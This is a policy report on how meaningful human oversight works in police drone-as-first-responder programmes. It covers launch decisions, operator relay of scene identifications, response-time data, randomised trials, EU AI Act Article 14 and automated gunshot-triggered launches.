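# Human oversight of police drones when decisions take seconds

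## What police drone operators oversee, and when oversight counts as meaningful

In a drone as first responder (DFR) programme, police keep small camera drones at fixed sites around a city, usually on rooftops, and launch one to an emergency call, often before any officer arrives. The operator flies or supervises the drone remotely and reports what it shows; departments also call operators pilots or teleoperators. Police in Chula Vista, a Californian city of about 277,000 people, began the first programme in October 2018, during a federal trial of drones in shared airspace. King, Major and McCollum counted at least 16 US police departments with active programmes in *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023).

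Most police drones carry cameras, often a thermal sensor, and sometimes a loudspeaker or a light. Only a few can apply force themselves, and these are recent and disputed. So when a police drone contributes to somebody getting hurt, the most likely reason is that an officer acted on the operator's description of a scene the officer had not yet seen. Human oversight of a police drone therefore involves two people. The operator oversees the drone and its software, and the officer has to judge what the operator passes on.

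### From the emergency call to the flight record

*Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 technology brief from CJTTEC, a testing centre funded by the US Justice Department, divides a typical response into five stages: triage, deploy, monitor and inform, return, and document.

In triage, staff judge what a drone could add to each incoming call. They usually get the details from the department's computer-aided dispatch system, and some departments also stream them the live audio of emergency calls. They may work in a dedicated drone centre, in the 911 centre, or in a real-time crime centre, a room where police combine cameras and other live data. They weigh the weather, the distance and the type of call. When several calls qualify at once, they rank them, and they may divert a drone that is already in the air. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a city of roughly 60,000, the decision goes through two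 people. A call handler listens to the caller, runs through a mental checklist and requests a drone, and an operator on one of two rooftops launches it once the flight is authorised.

Police deploy drones in one of three ways. In an on-site manual launch, the operator flies the drone from the launch site. In a remote manual launch, the operator launches and steers the drone from a distant centre. An external sensor, such as a gunshot detector, usually triggers what CJTTEC calls an autonomous launch, and software then flies the drone to the scene with minimal human involvement.

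The word "autonomous" can refer to how a drone flies or how the decision to launch it is made, and the two matter differently for oversight. Police in Miami Beach are testing a feature that sends a drone when an officer requests backup at a traffic stop. The officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and the drone takes off and flies itself there. Software does the flying, but the officer, not the operator, decides that a drone should come. In a sensor-triggered launch, a device or a piece of software, such as a gunshot detector, starts the flight without a person's decision. Most flights in Miami Beach are still manual, and CJTTEC describes dispatch without human involvement as the next step for DFR programmes, not the current norm.

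Once the drone is over the scene, the operator controls the camera and relays what it shows to dispatchers and officers. In Chula Vista, the operator is also a trained incident manager who offers tactical information as well as a description, and the video goes to the phones of officers, supervisors and commanders. Officers could in principle check the operator's account against the video, but they have much less chance to do so while driving fast to the call.

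The drone returns when the call ends or the battery runs low, and staff check it for damage in person or through cameras at the dock. Someone logs the flight in the records system, and the video may go to the department's evidence store. Many departments also publish flight histories. Brookhaven's public page lists the flight path, the address and a summary of the incident.

### Permission to fly out of sight

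The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates police drone flights as aviation. Its basic rules for small drones, Part 107, require a certified remote pilot and, by default, someone who can see the aircraft, which limits flights to about 1 to 1.5 miles from the launch site. Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft directly, can double that range or more. To fly BVLOS, police obtain a waiver of the rule in Part 91 of the regulations that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft.

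The number of staff needed under such permission has fallen quickly. King and colleagues described how, in 2023, a licensed pilot still had to stand where the drone was visible, usually on a roof, holding a controller. The rooftop pilot could take over at once if a low-flying helicopter appeared that the operator indoors had not noticed. Trained observers also watched the sky. At the end of 2024, the police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received a waiver to fly without a dedicated person watching from a roof. Government Technology called the waiver the first of its kind.

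In April 2025 the FAA sped up its waiver process. Most applications now clear within a week, according to CJTTEC, where agencies used to apply up to 90 days ahead and often waited for months. The new waiver also combines several older approvals, according to Gardner on the trade site Police1, and the police in Noblesville, Indiana, received theirs in 23 hours and 47 minutes. The FAA reserves this fast route for government aircraft operators that qualify as public safety organisations, and the height and distance it permits depend on their safety and detection equipment. It still reviews case by case any public safety request for one operator to fly several drones, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. Ryan's (2026) *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported on 3 December 2026 that Part 108, a general rule for BVLOS flight, was still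 under federal review.

Using a freedom-of-information release, the digital-rights group EFF found that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained FAA waivers between April 2025 and February 2026, compared with 976 waivers granted in the previous seven years. But the total includes fire and emergency-management agencies, and having a waiver does not mean an agency is running a programme, as EFF notes. CJTTEC estimated in January 2026 that 1,700 agencies used drones in some capacity and that only several dozen had a DFR programme, though it conceded that nobody knows the exact number. The gap is probably partly real, since a waiver costs little and a network of launch sites costs a lot, and partly due to counts lagging behind a fast-growing field.

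This FAA licensing covers only the risk that the drone will hit another aircraft or fall on someone. It leaves the police department to judge whether the operator can tell a phone from a pistol, or can stop an officer from acting on a mistake.

### Four decisions that can fall within seconds

Four decisions in this workflow can require an answer within seconds. A person or a device decides whether to launch the drone. Someone decides what the picture shows, for instance whether a man is holding a gun and whether he is the man the caller meant. The operator decides what to tell the officers and how to word it. The fourth decision, which arises only occasionally, is whether to have the drone do something physical, such as deliver the overdose drug naloxone or a defibrillator or, in rare and contested cases, use force.

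Of the four, launch and relay happen on nearly every flight, and physical action is the rarest. High-stakes identification is less common than the showcase examples suggest. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights that found many were for low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

King and colleagues recount a 2019 call in Chula Vista that shows how identification and relay work together. A caller reported a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. The drone arrived before the officers, and the operator told them that the man was acting strangely and appeared to be talking to himself, which left open whether the gun was real. A little later the operator saw him light a cigarette with the object, and the officers learned that it was not a real handgun in time to change how they approached him. They approached without drawing their weapons and arrested him for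 possessing narcotics. One successful case does not show how often operators make such identifications correctly.

The intervention window is the time between when a person could first notice a problem and when the action can no longer be stopped. Its length differs greatly among the four decisions. An operator can recall a drone that should not have taken off, so a bad launch mostly wastes minutes and intrudes somewhat on privacy. A wrong identification can be corrected until somebody acts on it. For the relay, the window closes when the officer acts, at a moment the operator does not choose and may not foresee. For an object dropped or a device fired, it closes at release.

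When software takes part in a decision, designers can give the operator one of two roles. In approval mode, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. In veto mode, it acts unless a person stops it within a set time. If the operator is too busy, distracted or unsure to respond, the system does nothing in approval mode but goes ahead in veto mode. With a camera drone, both failures are tolerable on most calls, since approval mode may make the drone arrive late and veto mode may send it needlessly over someone's garden. When the action is a use of force, failure in veto mode is far more serious, because the system can use force that no person has approved.

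### What research on oversight asks of the overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight exists to reduce risk, so it is effective when the person overseeing a machine is in a position to reduce that risk. They set four conditions for effective oversight.

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A mere observer lacks this, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default.
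- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the action that would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that an ordinary mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. A police drone operator who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm was therefore not morally responsible for preventing it, even if the job description assigned that task. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that when organisations design oversight badly, they give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", and so create an illusion of control.

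Sterz and colleagues think oversight can be effective even when the overseer has only seconds to act. Their example is a worker who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they allow that others might call it an involuntary reaction. The example applies only partly to drones. The factory worker has to recognise one cue and press one button, which always does the same thing. A drone operator who sees a small dark object in somebody's hand has to interpret it, describe it and get a busy officer to take in the description, which can't be done by reflex. Sterz and colleagues do list time pressure among the things that defeat oversight, since a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning and an override available for only a split second may be impossible to use. In police work, having enough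 time should be a separate condition for effective oversight.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, writing about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, proposed two requirements for meaningful human control over a system. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts their own responsibility for its effects.

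When a gunshot detector triggers a flight, the department sends the drone because someone may have been shot, but the detector responds only to sound. If a firework sets it off, the flight no longer serves the department's reason for it, and tracking has failed even with an operator at the desk. Tracing concerns who connected the detector to the launch site and whether that person knew how often fireworks would trigger it. On this view, control can lie largely with people far from the incident, including the commander who chose which calls justify a flight. Gaube and colleagues allow for the same idea when they distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from slower, systemic oversight that redesigns the system or the task. This usefully corrects the picture of oversight as one alert person with a finger on a button, but it does not help during an incident. Once a flight is under way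 and a wrong description has gone out over the radio, the test is whether somebody can still change the outcome.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires similar conditions. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and decide in a given case to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking other evidence. Article 26 adds that overseers need competence, training, authority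 and support.

The list does not include time to act. A court might read it into the word "effectively", or into the requirement that oversight measures suit the context of use, but the article does not require providers to leave the overseer a minimum number of seconds. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, two competent people must normally verify the match before anyone acts on it, but Union or national law may lift that requirement for law enforcement where it would be disproportionate.

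These duties do not yet apply to police systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. An amending regulation postponed the start from 2 August 2026, and National Law Review lists law enforcement among the uses affected. Most of the technical standards detailing the high-risk requirements are still in development. Systems already in service stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems meant for public authorities.

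How much of a DFR programme Article 14 will cover depends on what the software does. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police or prioritises their dispatch is high-risk, even if a human call-taker makes the final decision. Software that launches a police drone on its own would plausibly count as dispatching, though the Commission does not discuss that case. A tool that combines data from responders, drones and sensors into an overview for the commander on the scene is exempt if it only arranges facts, such as the location and body temperature of casualties, and does not evaluate them. The guidelines' separate list of law-enforcement uses covers assessing who may become a victim or an offender, polygraphs, judging the reliability of evidence, and profiling. Software that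 marks an object in live video as a weapon does not clearly fit any of these categories.

If the final guidelines keep this approach, European law will regulate AI that decides whether to send police more strictly than AI that describes the scene to them. For decisions made in seconds, the stricter rules should apply to AI that describes the scene, because a bad dispatch is easier to undo than a bad description. Article 14 does not bind American departments and is at most a model for them.

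### The test, and how oversight fails it

Together, these accounts yield a five-part test. Oversight is meaningful only if the person has the information, time, competence, authority and working means to change the outcome. All five must hold at once for the particular decision.

| Condition | At the drone desk | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A picture and call details good enough to reveal the error | Epistemic access; the Article 14 duties on monitoring and interpreting |
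| Time | An intervention window longer than it takes to notice, decide and act | Time pressure as Sterz and colleagues describe it; not listed in Article 14 |
| Competence | Training in reading aerial video and in how the software fails | Tracing; the Article 14 duty on capacities and limits; Article 26 |
| Authority | Standing to recall the drone, overrule the software or correct an earlier relay | Causal power; the Article 14 power to override; Article 26 |
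| Working means | A control or radio channel that actually alters what happens next | Causal power without pseudo-options; the stop button |

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as something that makes the other conditions more likely. This report includes it because a department can train for it and an outsider can check whether the department has done so.

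The rooftop pilot of 2023 passed this test for one risk, mid-air collision. That pilot had a direct view of the sky, a licence, the authority to take over and a live controller, and would usually spot a helicopter with some seconds to spare. The same pilot had no role in addressing the risk that officers would misread a scene.

Two of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, self-control and fitting intentions, have no row in the table. A department can supply the five things listed there before a shift begins, but it can only encourage attention and good motives. A person who has all five can therefore still let an error pass. An operator who expects to file a report after every override may override less, as Sterz and colleagues suspect of overseers generally, and an operator who is also a police officer may hesitate to contradict a colleague on the radio. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues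 (2025) add in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that long stretches of monitoring can make the work monotonous and detached from what drew experts to their field.

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible but cannot change a wrong outcome, or could but in practice does not. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a ride-hailing platform where "human oversight exists formally" while an algorithm sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything. The two failures call for different evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can show that an operator had a stop button and a certificate, but only observation can show whether operators notice errors and act on them.

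The other failure, in which the person could not have changed anything, could have happened on the taco shop call if the timing had been different. In this version, the operator has reported a man with a gun, and a patrol car is around the corner. Two seconds after the officers step out, the man lights his cigarette. The operator sees this, understands that the report was wrong and presses the transmit key, but another unit is talking on the channel. By the time the channel clears, the officers have acted on the first message. The flight record will show that a certified operator was at the desk from launch to landing, with a sharp picture and the authority to correct the report, but the operator had no way to get the correction to the officers in time.

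## How much time deployment records show operators have

The operator in the altered taco shop call did not have time to correct a mistake. Whether an operator does depends largely on how long the drone has been overhead when officers arrive. The programmes described here publish response times but not this interval, so outsiders have to calculate it by subtracting the drone's response time from the officers'. This works only if both times are measured from the same event, and in many comparisons they probably are not.

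### When the clock starts

A response time can start when the caller reaches 911, when a dispatcher assigns an officer or when the operator launches the drone. These events can be minutes apart.

Montgomery County, Maryland, has flown drones to emergency calls since November 2023. By April 2024 its public dashboard gave an average arrival time of just over one minute across 541 calls, according to WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024). DroneXL (2026) put the average at about 53 seconds in July 2026, after 2,064 calls. Neither source specifies when the timing starts, but it almost certainly starts at launch. The county's usual drone, a DJI Matrice 350, has a top speed of about 35 miles an hour, according to the Montgomery County Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program*. In 53 seconds it can cover about half a mile, or less with the climb to 200 feet or more. The flight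 alone would therefore take up the whole 53 seconds, leaving no time for a caller to explain the problem or for an operator to decide to send a drone.

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, measured from the call instead. He studied 652 of the county's drone deployments between December 2025 and April 2026. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call and patrol officers a median of 12.3 minutes, according to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*. If the flight takes about a minute, more than three and a half minutes of a typical response pass before the drone leaves the roof. This estimate is rough because it subtracts an average flight time from a median response time for a different period. Part of the delay is the time the caller spends talking and the operator spends listening. Some of it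 may occur because a drone is finishing another call or an officer requests one late.

Chula Vista's figures have the same gap. In July 2024 the Chula Vista Police Department (2024) gave an average drone response time of 110 seconds. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* stated that the drones can be over a scene within 90 seconds, then gave response times to 911 calls of four to five minutes for drones and six to nine for officers. Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, an analysis of the city's public data, found that drones took about 3.5 minutes to reach the most urgent calls in 2024 and patrol units nearly 8. The department does not state when its 110 seconds begin, but they are probably flight time. The Matrice 350, which the department flies, covers about a mile in 110 seconds, a plausible average flight in a city with four rooftop launch sites. The longer figures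 probably start with the call, since they appear beside officers' times.

The average of 97 seconds that the Chula Vista Police Department (2026) reported in May 2026 also needs adjusting, because it covers only flights on which the drone arrived before patrol officers. Leaving out the other flights makes drones look faster. In 2024, when the department published both averages, drones took 93 seconds when they arrived first and 110 seconds overall, which implies an average of about 160 seconds on the other flights.

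Brookhaven's average in 2024 was 70 seconds, over more than 1,700 calls. This too is probably flight time, because CJTTEC says the drone often arrives within 70 seconds once someone has authorised the launch.

Comparing a drone time counted from launch with a patrol time counted from the call can greatly exaggerate the time a drone saves. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco PD Flight Dashboard* shows an average response time of 84 seconds and an "86% average reduction in response time", based on 11 calls and with no definition of either number. An 86% cut to 84 seconds implies a starting figure of ten minutes. If the ten minutes run from the call and the 84 seconds from launch, the drone figure omits most of the time spent answering the call. Comparing Montgomery's dashboard average of 53 seconds with patrol's 12.3 minutes would give a reduction of 93%, but the reduction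 is 63% when both times are counted from the call. The Marshall Project (2023) compared Chula Vista's average of under two minutes with officer response times of more than 20 minutes in 14 of 15 other departments. Those times come from different cities and are probably counted from different starting points as well.

A department can start timing from the call only after linking its flight software to its dispatch system. The *San Rafael PD Flight Dashboard*, published by the police department in San Rafael, California, states that its statistics begin on 20 February 2026, when the department completed this link. The department had logged every flight since the programme began.

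Departments also have to decide which arrival ends the measured response time. San Francisco police told Mission Local (2026) that they had not settled whether a drone's arrival would count in the city's public response times. If it does, the published times could fall without any officer arriving sooner. Matt Dorsey, the city supervisor for the district where police plan to try the drones, supports the programme but thinks it should not change how police record officers' response times.

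### What the randomised trials measured

Ordinary programme data cannot show what effect drones have, because operators choose which calls get one. They favour calls that are urgent, nearby and still in progress, and officers hurry to many of those anyway. In an interview for the South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026), Mourtgos described randomised experiments that he and his colleagues ran in two police departments. They randomly chose which calls received a drone in one department and on which days drones were available in the other. Mourtgos did not say which method Montgomery County used.

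Assigning drones to calls by lot compares similar calls with and without a drone, but it understates the drones' effect. A drone that settles one call frees an officer for the next, so calls without a drone benefit too. Switching the whole programme on and off by day captures that benefit but leaves fewer units of comparison. Mourtgos reported that response times fell across the areas with drones in both departments, including on calls that only a patrol officer attended.

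In Montgomery County, almost half the drones arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. When both a drone and officers went to a call, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, or about 127 calls, the operator decided that no officer had to attend.

These results come from a trial in which staff on rooftops kept the drones in sight. In July 2026 the county announced a move to docked drones at six sites without rooftop observers, and one team in the operations centre now covers all the sites, according to DroneXL. A dock can launch a drone in about 20 seconds, which may reduce the 4.6 minutes a little. But most of the delay comes before launch, such as when a caller takes two minutes to explain what is happening, and a faster dock doesn't shorten that part.

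### One call from pick-up to arrival

A police captain in Montgomery County told WTOP about a caller who reported a man outside a 7-Eleven gesturing as if he had a handgun. The drone operator zoomed in and saw that the man was holding a phone, scrolling through social media and then pointing it at people again. Officers still went, but more to check on his welfare than to face a threat. The captain gave no times for the call, so the timeline below assumes the trial's median speeds, including a 53-second flight.

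| Time since the call | Event | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The caller reaches 911 | Listen to the call live |
| About 3:45 | The drone takes off | Fly, and keep listening |
| 4:36 | The drone arrives, at roughly the time a dispatcher assigns officers | Start watching |
| 4:36 to 12:18 | Officers drive to the scene | Describe what the camera shows, check it, phone the caller, correct mistakes |
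| 12:18 | Officers arrive and approach the man | Warn them by radio, if the channel is free |

The operator watches for 7 minutes and 42 seconds before any officer has to act. This figure is the difference between two medians, which is not the same as the median head start, and individual calls will vary widely, but the head start is on the order of minutes. Other sources give shorter intervals. The Chula Vista data imply a head start of about four and a half minutes on the most urgent calls. A police official quoted in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* said that drones arrive three to six minutes before officers.

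On a call like this one, early arrival gives people more time to judge what they see. Without a drone, the first person who could identify the object would be an officer facing the man, with perhaps a second or two to decide. A drone operator can watch him from a distance and wait. A phone held like a pistol may be impossible to recognise in one frame, but the operator can see what it is once the man starts scrolling. In Chula Vista, the operator likewise recognised the lighter by waiting until the man used it.

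When a drone arrives before officers do, the extra minutes help most with facts that stay the same while officers drive, such as where a man is, what he is carrying and whether he matches the caller's description. They help much less with what happens once officers arrive. An operator can spend seven minutes establishing that the man is holding a phone, and the man may still reach into his jacket as the officers get out of the car. The time to intervene is then as short as it would have been without the drone.

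Head starts also tend to be shorter on urgent calls, because officers drive faster to them. The operator's head start is four and a half minutes on the most urgent calls in Chula Vista and nearly eight on a typical call in Montgomery, although the cities differ in other ways. If drones free up patrol officers, as the trials suggest, officers will arrive sooner and the head start will shrink somewhat.

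On many flights, the drone does not arrive before officers do. In Montgomery County, officers arrived first, or at the same time, on about a quarter of the calls that both attended. Bloomington, Minnesota, sent drones to 396 calls during a two-week trial of a DFR programme, and they arrived before other responders 47% of the time, according to the City of Bloomington's *Police drones offer a new view for public safety*. The city projects that a full programme could reach 89% of urgent calls within two minutes, but even then a patrol car that is already nearby may arrive first. A drone that arrives second may still be useful for following someone who runs, but its operator has to make sense of the scene while officers are already dealing with it, with no quiet period in which to check an identification.

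Counts of first arrivals can also mislead. The manufacturer Brinc's *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), drawing on a police dashboard in Schenectady, New York, reported that the drone arrived before any patrol car on 868 of 1,529 flights, and that 497 calls never required a ground unit. If the 868 include all of those calls, the drone was first on only about 36% of the calls that officers attended, not 57%. The same dashboard gives an average of 14 minutes in the air per call, but this can include the flights out and back and the time after officers arrived, so it does not measure how long the operator had to make a judgement.

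Chula Vista's totals suggest that its drones now arrive before officers less often. Up to July 2024, drones arrived first on about 74% of some 20,000 missions. Between then and May 2026, the department added roughly 5,000 missions and 2,340 first arrivals, or 47%. The department gives no reason for the drop. A sergeant told Government Technology that the department had begun to limit the calls it flies to, partly because of privacy concerns. If it dropped mostly minor calls, the rest would be calls that officers reach quickly, which could explain the change. The department may also have changed how it counts.

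### Calls that end without an officer

When an operator decides that no officer needs to attend, the intervention window doesn't close with an officer's arrival. The operator can keep watching until the battery runs out, up to about 55 minutes on the Matrice 350, and can phone the caller with questions. Operators seldom run short of time on these calls, but if they are wrong, no officer will be there to discover the mistake.

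Departments count such calls as savings, and Chula Vista had recorded 4,629 of them by May 2026. Almost all date from before July 2024. They made up about 22% of missions before then and about 6% since, which again fits a programme that has given up minor calls. The totals don't show how often police had to go back because the operator had missed something, such as a person lying out of the camera's view.

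San Francisco has designed a trial that could give a partial answer. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), registered for the city's police department in March 2026, covers only call types that the department considers low priority and suitable for a drone. For each eligible call in one police district, the operator flips a coin to decide whether a drone will handle it. The researchers compare calls that got a drone with calls in the same district that did not, and with similar calls in a second district. They planned for about 2,500 calls a month over three months. The main outcomes are how long a call waits for a response, how long it takes to clear, and how results differ between drone calls and officers' calls of the same type.

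Comparing outcomes is the most useful part for judging oversight. Because a coin flip determines which calls get a drone, officers and operators should face a similar mix of real problems and false alarms. If officers find something that needs action on 30% of calls and operators on only 15%, then probably either operators are missing things or officers are acting unnecessarily. The comparison could reveal a pattern that a count of officers saved would hide, though it would not show which individual calls an operator got wrong.

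The trial's design has weaknesses. Operators flip the coins themselves, so one who feels strongly about a call could ignore the result or flip again. Random assignment by a central computer would be harder to influence. The department is also evaluating its own programme. Because the trial excludes high-priority calls, it cannot show how well operators recognise weapons.

The registration lists drone flights from 18 May to 31 August 2026 and gives no results. In June, police told Mission Local they planned to start a DFR pilot in the city's South of Market area in the autumn, so the trial has probably been delayed. The city's Police Commission has since resisted approving a new order on drone use, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash*.

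### What the logs leave out

Public flight logs are good at showing where drones go and why. Government Technology found in Chula Vista's logs that disturbances involving a person accounted for nearly 12% of drone dispatches, mental health evaluations for 6% and domestic violence for 5%. But the stated reasons can mislead. The city labeled some flights "unknown problem", which sounds trivial but can mean that someone called 911 and only screamed. The police department has since started to change its labels.

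In a more recent audit, *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, Melendez and Myers (2026) found that San Francisco police went from dozens of drone flights a month in mid-2024 to more than 600 in February 2026. The flights were concentrated in three neighbourhoods, and the most common reason was a stolen vehicle. The reporters also sat in the operations centre while an operator followed a stolen minivan. "So far, I can only see a driver," the operator told officers over the radio. With "so far", the operator warned them that there might be passengers. The flight log would show an outsider that a drone had followed a stolen vehicle, but not whether the operator had given that warning.

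The Montgomery County Police Department's *ACP DFR Follow-Up Questions* (2024), its written answers to a civilian advisory body, lists what the department tracks: the number of calls and flights, response times, first arrivals, people located, drone-assisted arrests, and officers it did not have to send. Staff also write a brief narrative of each call and its outcome, and keep examples of de-escalation. The list does not include wrong identifications, corrections, operators' decisions to hold back uncertain reports, or near misses. The department explained that it chose measures related to the programme's goals, all of which are benefits. Some errors may well still turn up in the nightly narratives, or when the lieutenant in charge audits the programme for training problems.

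Bloomington reported no crashes, malfunctions or property damage during its pilot program. But the city did not report how many of the operators' descriptions turned out to be wrong, so a reader cannot tell whether there were no such errors or nobody looked for them.

Police departments probably have much of the missing information on timing. Montgomery County publishes the event number of each flight, which someone with access to the dispatch records could use to find when the call came in, when a dispatcher assigned officers and when they arrived. The department starts recording video only once the drone is over the scene, so the first frame marks the start of the operator's watch. Radio recordings would show when the operator first described the scene and when any correction followed. Without releasing any video, a department could publish how long the operator watched before giving the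 first description and how long officers had that description before they met the person. If it also published the number of corrections that came too late, outsiders could begin to see how often oversight existed in name only.

### Whether drones change the use of force

Departments often present DFR as a way to reduce force. The Chula Vista Police Department says live video has in many cases let officers delay approaching dangerous people and find alternatives to force. Its acting chief, Dan Peak, said drones had prevented many potential shootings, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*. This is plausible, and individual calls like the one outside the 7-Eleven support it, but neither the department nor Peak reports how often officers use force with drones and without them.

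*Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), an outside review for Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, similarly judged that evidence supported the claim of faster arrival but rated the evidence on de-escalation and force "anecdotal only". It advised the city against buying the system, partly on constitutional and cost grounds.

CJTTEC suggests that departments track police shootings, and use of force with and without drone help. These records would help, but a simple comparison could mislead because operators send drones to reports of weapons and fights. Officers may therefore use force more often on drone calls even if the drones make each of those calls safer. Randomly assigning drones to calls would solve that problem but require many calls, because force is rare. If, hypothetically, officers used force on one call in 200, a trial the size of Montgomery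 County's, with 652 deployments, would include about three cases, far too few to detect even a halving of the rate.

Mourtgos and his colleagues have completed another study, with a large urban police department, on how long incidents take to resolve and whether drones affect the use of force. The University of South Carolina expected them to publish it in the summer of 2026. In September, Mourtgos told the South Seattle Emerald that he could not yet comment on specific public safety outcomes.

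Even a clear fall in the overall use of force could hide encounters that drones helped make violent. Drones might prevent ten violent encounters by showing that a suspected gun is a phone, and cause one when an operator mistakes a phone for a gun. A department that counted only the total would see nine fewer violent encounters and might never investigate the one its operator helped cause.

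## Deciding whether to launch

In most DFR programmes, a person decides whether to launch a drone. In a growing number of products, software or a sensor can trigger the launch, and the time people have to object varies widely between products.

### Who or what sends the drone

According to CJTTEC, the call handler in Brookhaven mentally checks whether the drone would stay in sight, what type of call it is, how safe the responding officers are, and whether a drone could show them anything before they arrive. The rooftop operator can presumably still hold the drone back, for instance because of wind. Neither faces a deadline, because the drone stays on the roof if they hesitate. Once it is flying, they have up to about 70 seconds to recall it before it arrives.

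Police in Miami Beach have less time to think, because officers there can reach a disturbance in 45 to 50 seconds. Lieutenant Raymond Diaz, who runs the department's intelligence centre, described its practice in Skydio's *Inside Miami Beach PD's DFR Program*. Staff launch for urgent calls and calls in progress, and if two calls compete for one drone, a search for a fleeing suspect takes priority over a burglar alarm. When a number-plate reader flags a car, one specialist checks whether the match is valid while a colleague launches the drone. The check comes too late to prevent the flight, but it can still prevent officers from stopping the wrong driver if the specialist finishes before the operator directs patrol cars to the vehicle.

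Aerodome, a drone system owned by the police-technology company Flock Safety, can determine whether an emergency call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one, according to CJTTEC. The trade site DRONELIFE (2025) reported that the system uses live call transcripts to deploy a drone automatically, whereas Flock Safety describes an operator who reads the transcript, assesses the situation and launches. Departments can probably set it up either way. The operator Flock describes can refuse to launch and can take as long as the call lasts to decide, but if the launch is automatic, the operator can only recall the drone, and has roughly 86 seconds to do so, based on the average response time that DRONELIFE gives. A more limited tool from Motorola Solutions flags keywords such as "heart attack" to help a dispatcher decide faster whether to send a drone with medical supplies. The dispatcher can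 ignore the flag if the caller is using the phrase figuratively.

ShotSpotter, a network of rooftop microphones made by SoundThinking, is the best known of the gunshot detectors that can trigger a launch. According to SoundThinking's sales sheet *Advanced Gunshot Detection Meets Rapid Drone Response* (2025), the drone launches automatically when an alert comes in and often arrives within one to three minutes. The drone maker Skydio also advertises automatic launches from ShotSpotter alerts. DroneDJ (2026) reported in June that Uruguay's interior ministry was connecting the detectors in Montevideo to docked drones in the same way.

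Two American departments that SoundThinking presents as examples use approval mode, which keeps a person in the decision. In Pueblo, Colorado, staff must approve each launch because of wind, other missions in the area or the limits of the drones' coverage, according to SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*. These reasons concern whether the drone can fly there, not whether anyone fired a gun. In Omaha, Nebraska, an operator can launch about 20 seconds after an alert and the drone typically arrives within 90 seconds, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*. The 90 seconds probably start with the alert or the launch, not the shot, since checking the sound takes up to a minute before the alert.

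A system that combines EAGL's gunshot sensors with DefendEye's drones is at the other extreme. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Drone System Integrates Wireless Gunshot Detection for Rapid Response* (2025), software checks the sound, the drone launches in under ten seconds, and it is above the shooter in under 20. A person watching could at most send the drone back, and would have about ten seconds to do so while it was on its way.

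An alert from an officer's own equipment differs from other triggers because the officer has usually decided to ask for help. Miami Beach's body-camera feature works this way, as does a radio that Motorola Solutions (2025) announced with the drone maker BRINC. Pressing the radio's emergency button creates a mission in the command centre's software, and a drone "can take flight" to the officer or, in a chase, to the officer's predicted location. It is unclear whether anyone has to approve the flight. A Motorola vice-president spoke of the radio requesting support from command, while BRINC's chief executive told DRONELIFE that the button would trigger the take-off. Either way, an operator would rarely have reason to refuse, and an accidental press wastes only one flight.

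### One minute to check a gunshot

The closest evidence on how well people check machine alerts this quickly comes from ShotSpotter's reviewers. At least three sensors must pick up a bang before the system can raise an alert, according to SoundThinking's *San Francisco’s Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology*. A computer classifies the sound, and a reviewer receives a clip of it with one second of audio on either side. A reporter for BBC's *Inside the controversial US gunshot-detection firm* watched one reviewer make each decision in less than a minute. She listened to the clip, studied the waveform, checked how many sensors had picked up the sound and whether they formed a directional pattern, and then clicked a button to send police.

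This is approval mode, and in principle a strong form of it, because police never receive an alert if the reviewer rejects the sound. The reviewer has the authority and means to stop a mistake, and enough time to play a short clip several times. But the reviewer lacks information, since a firework and a pistol can sound alike and nobody in the review room can see the street.

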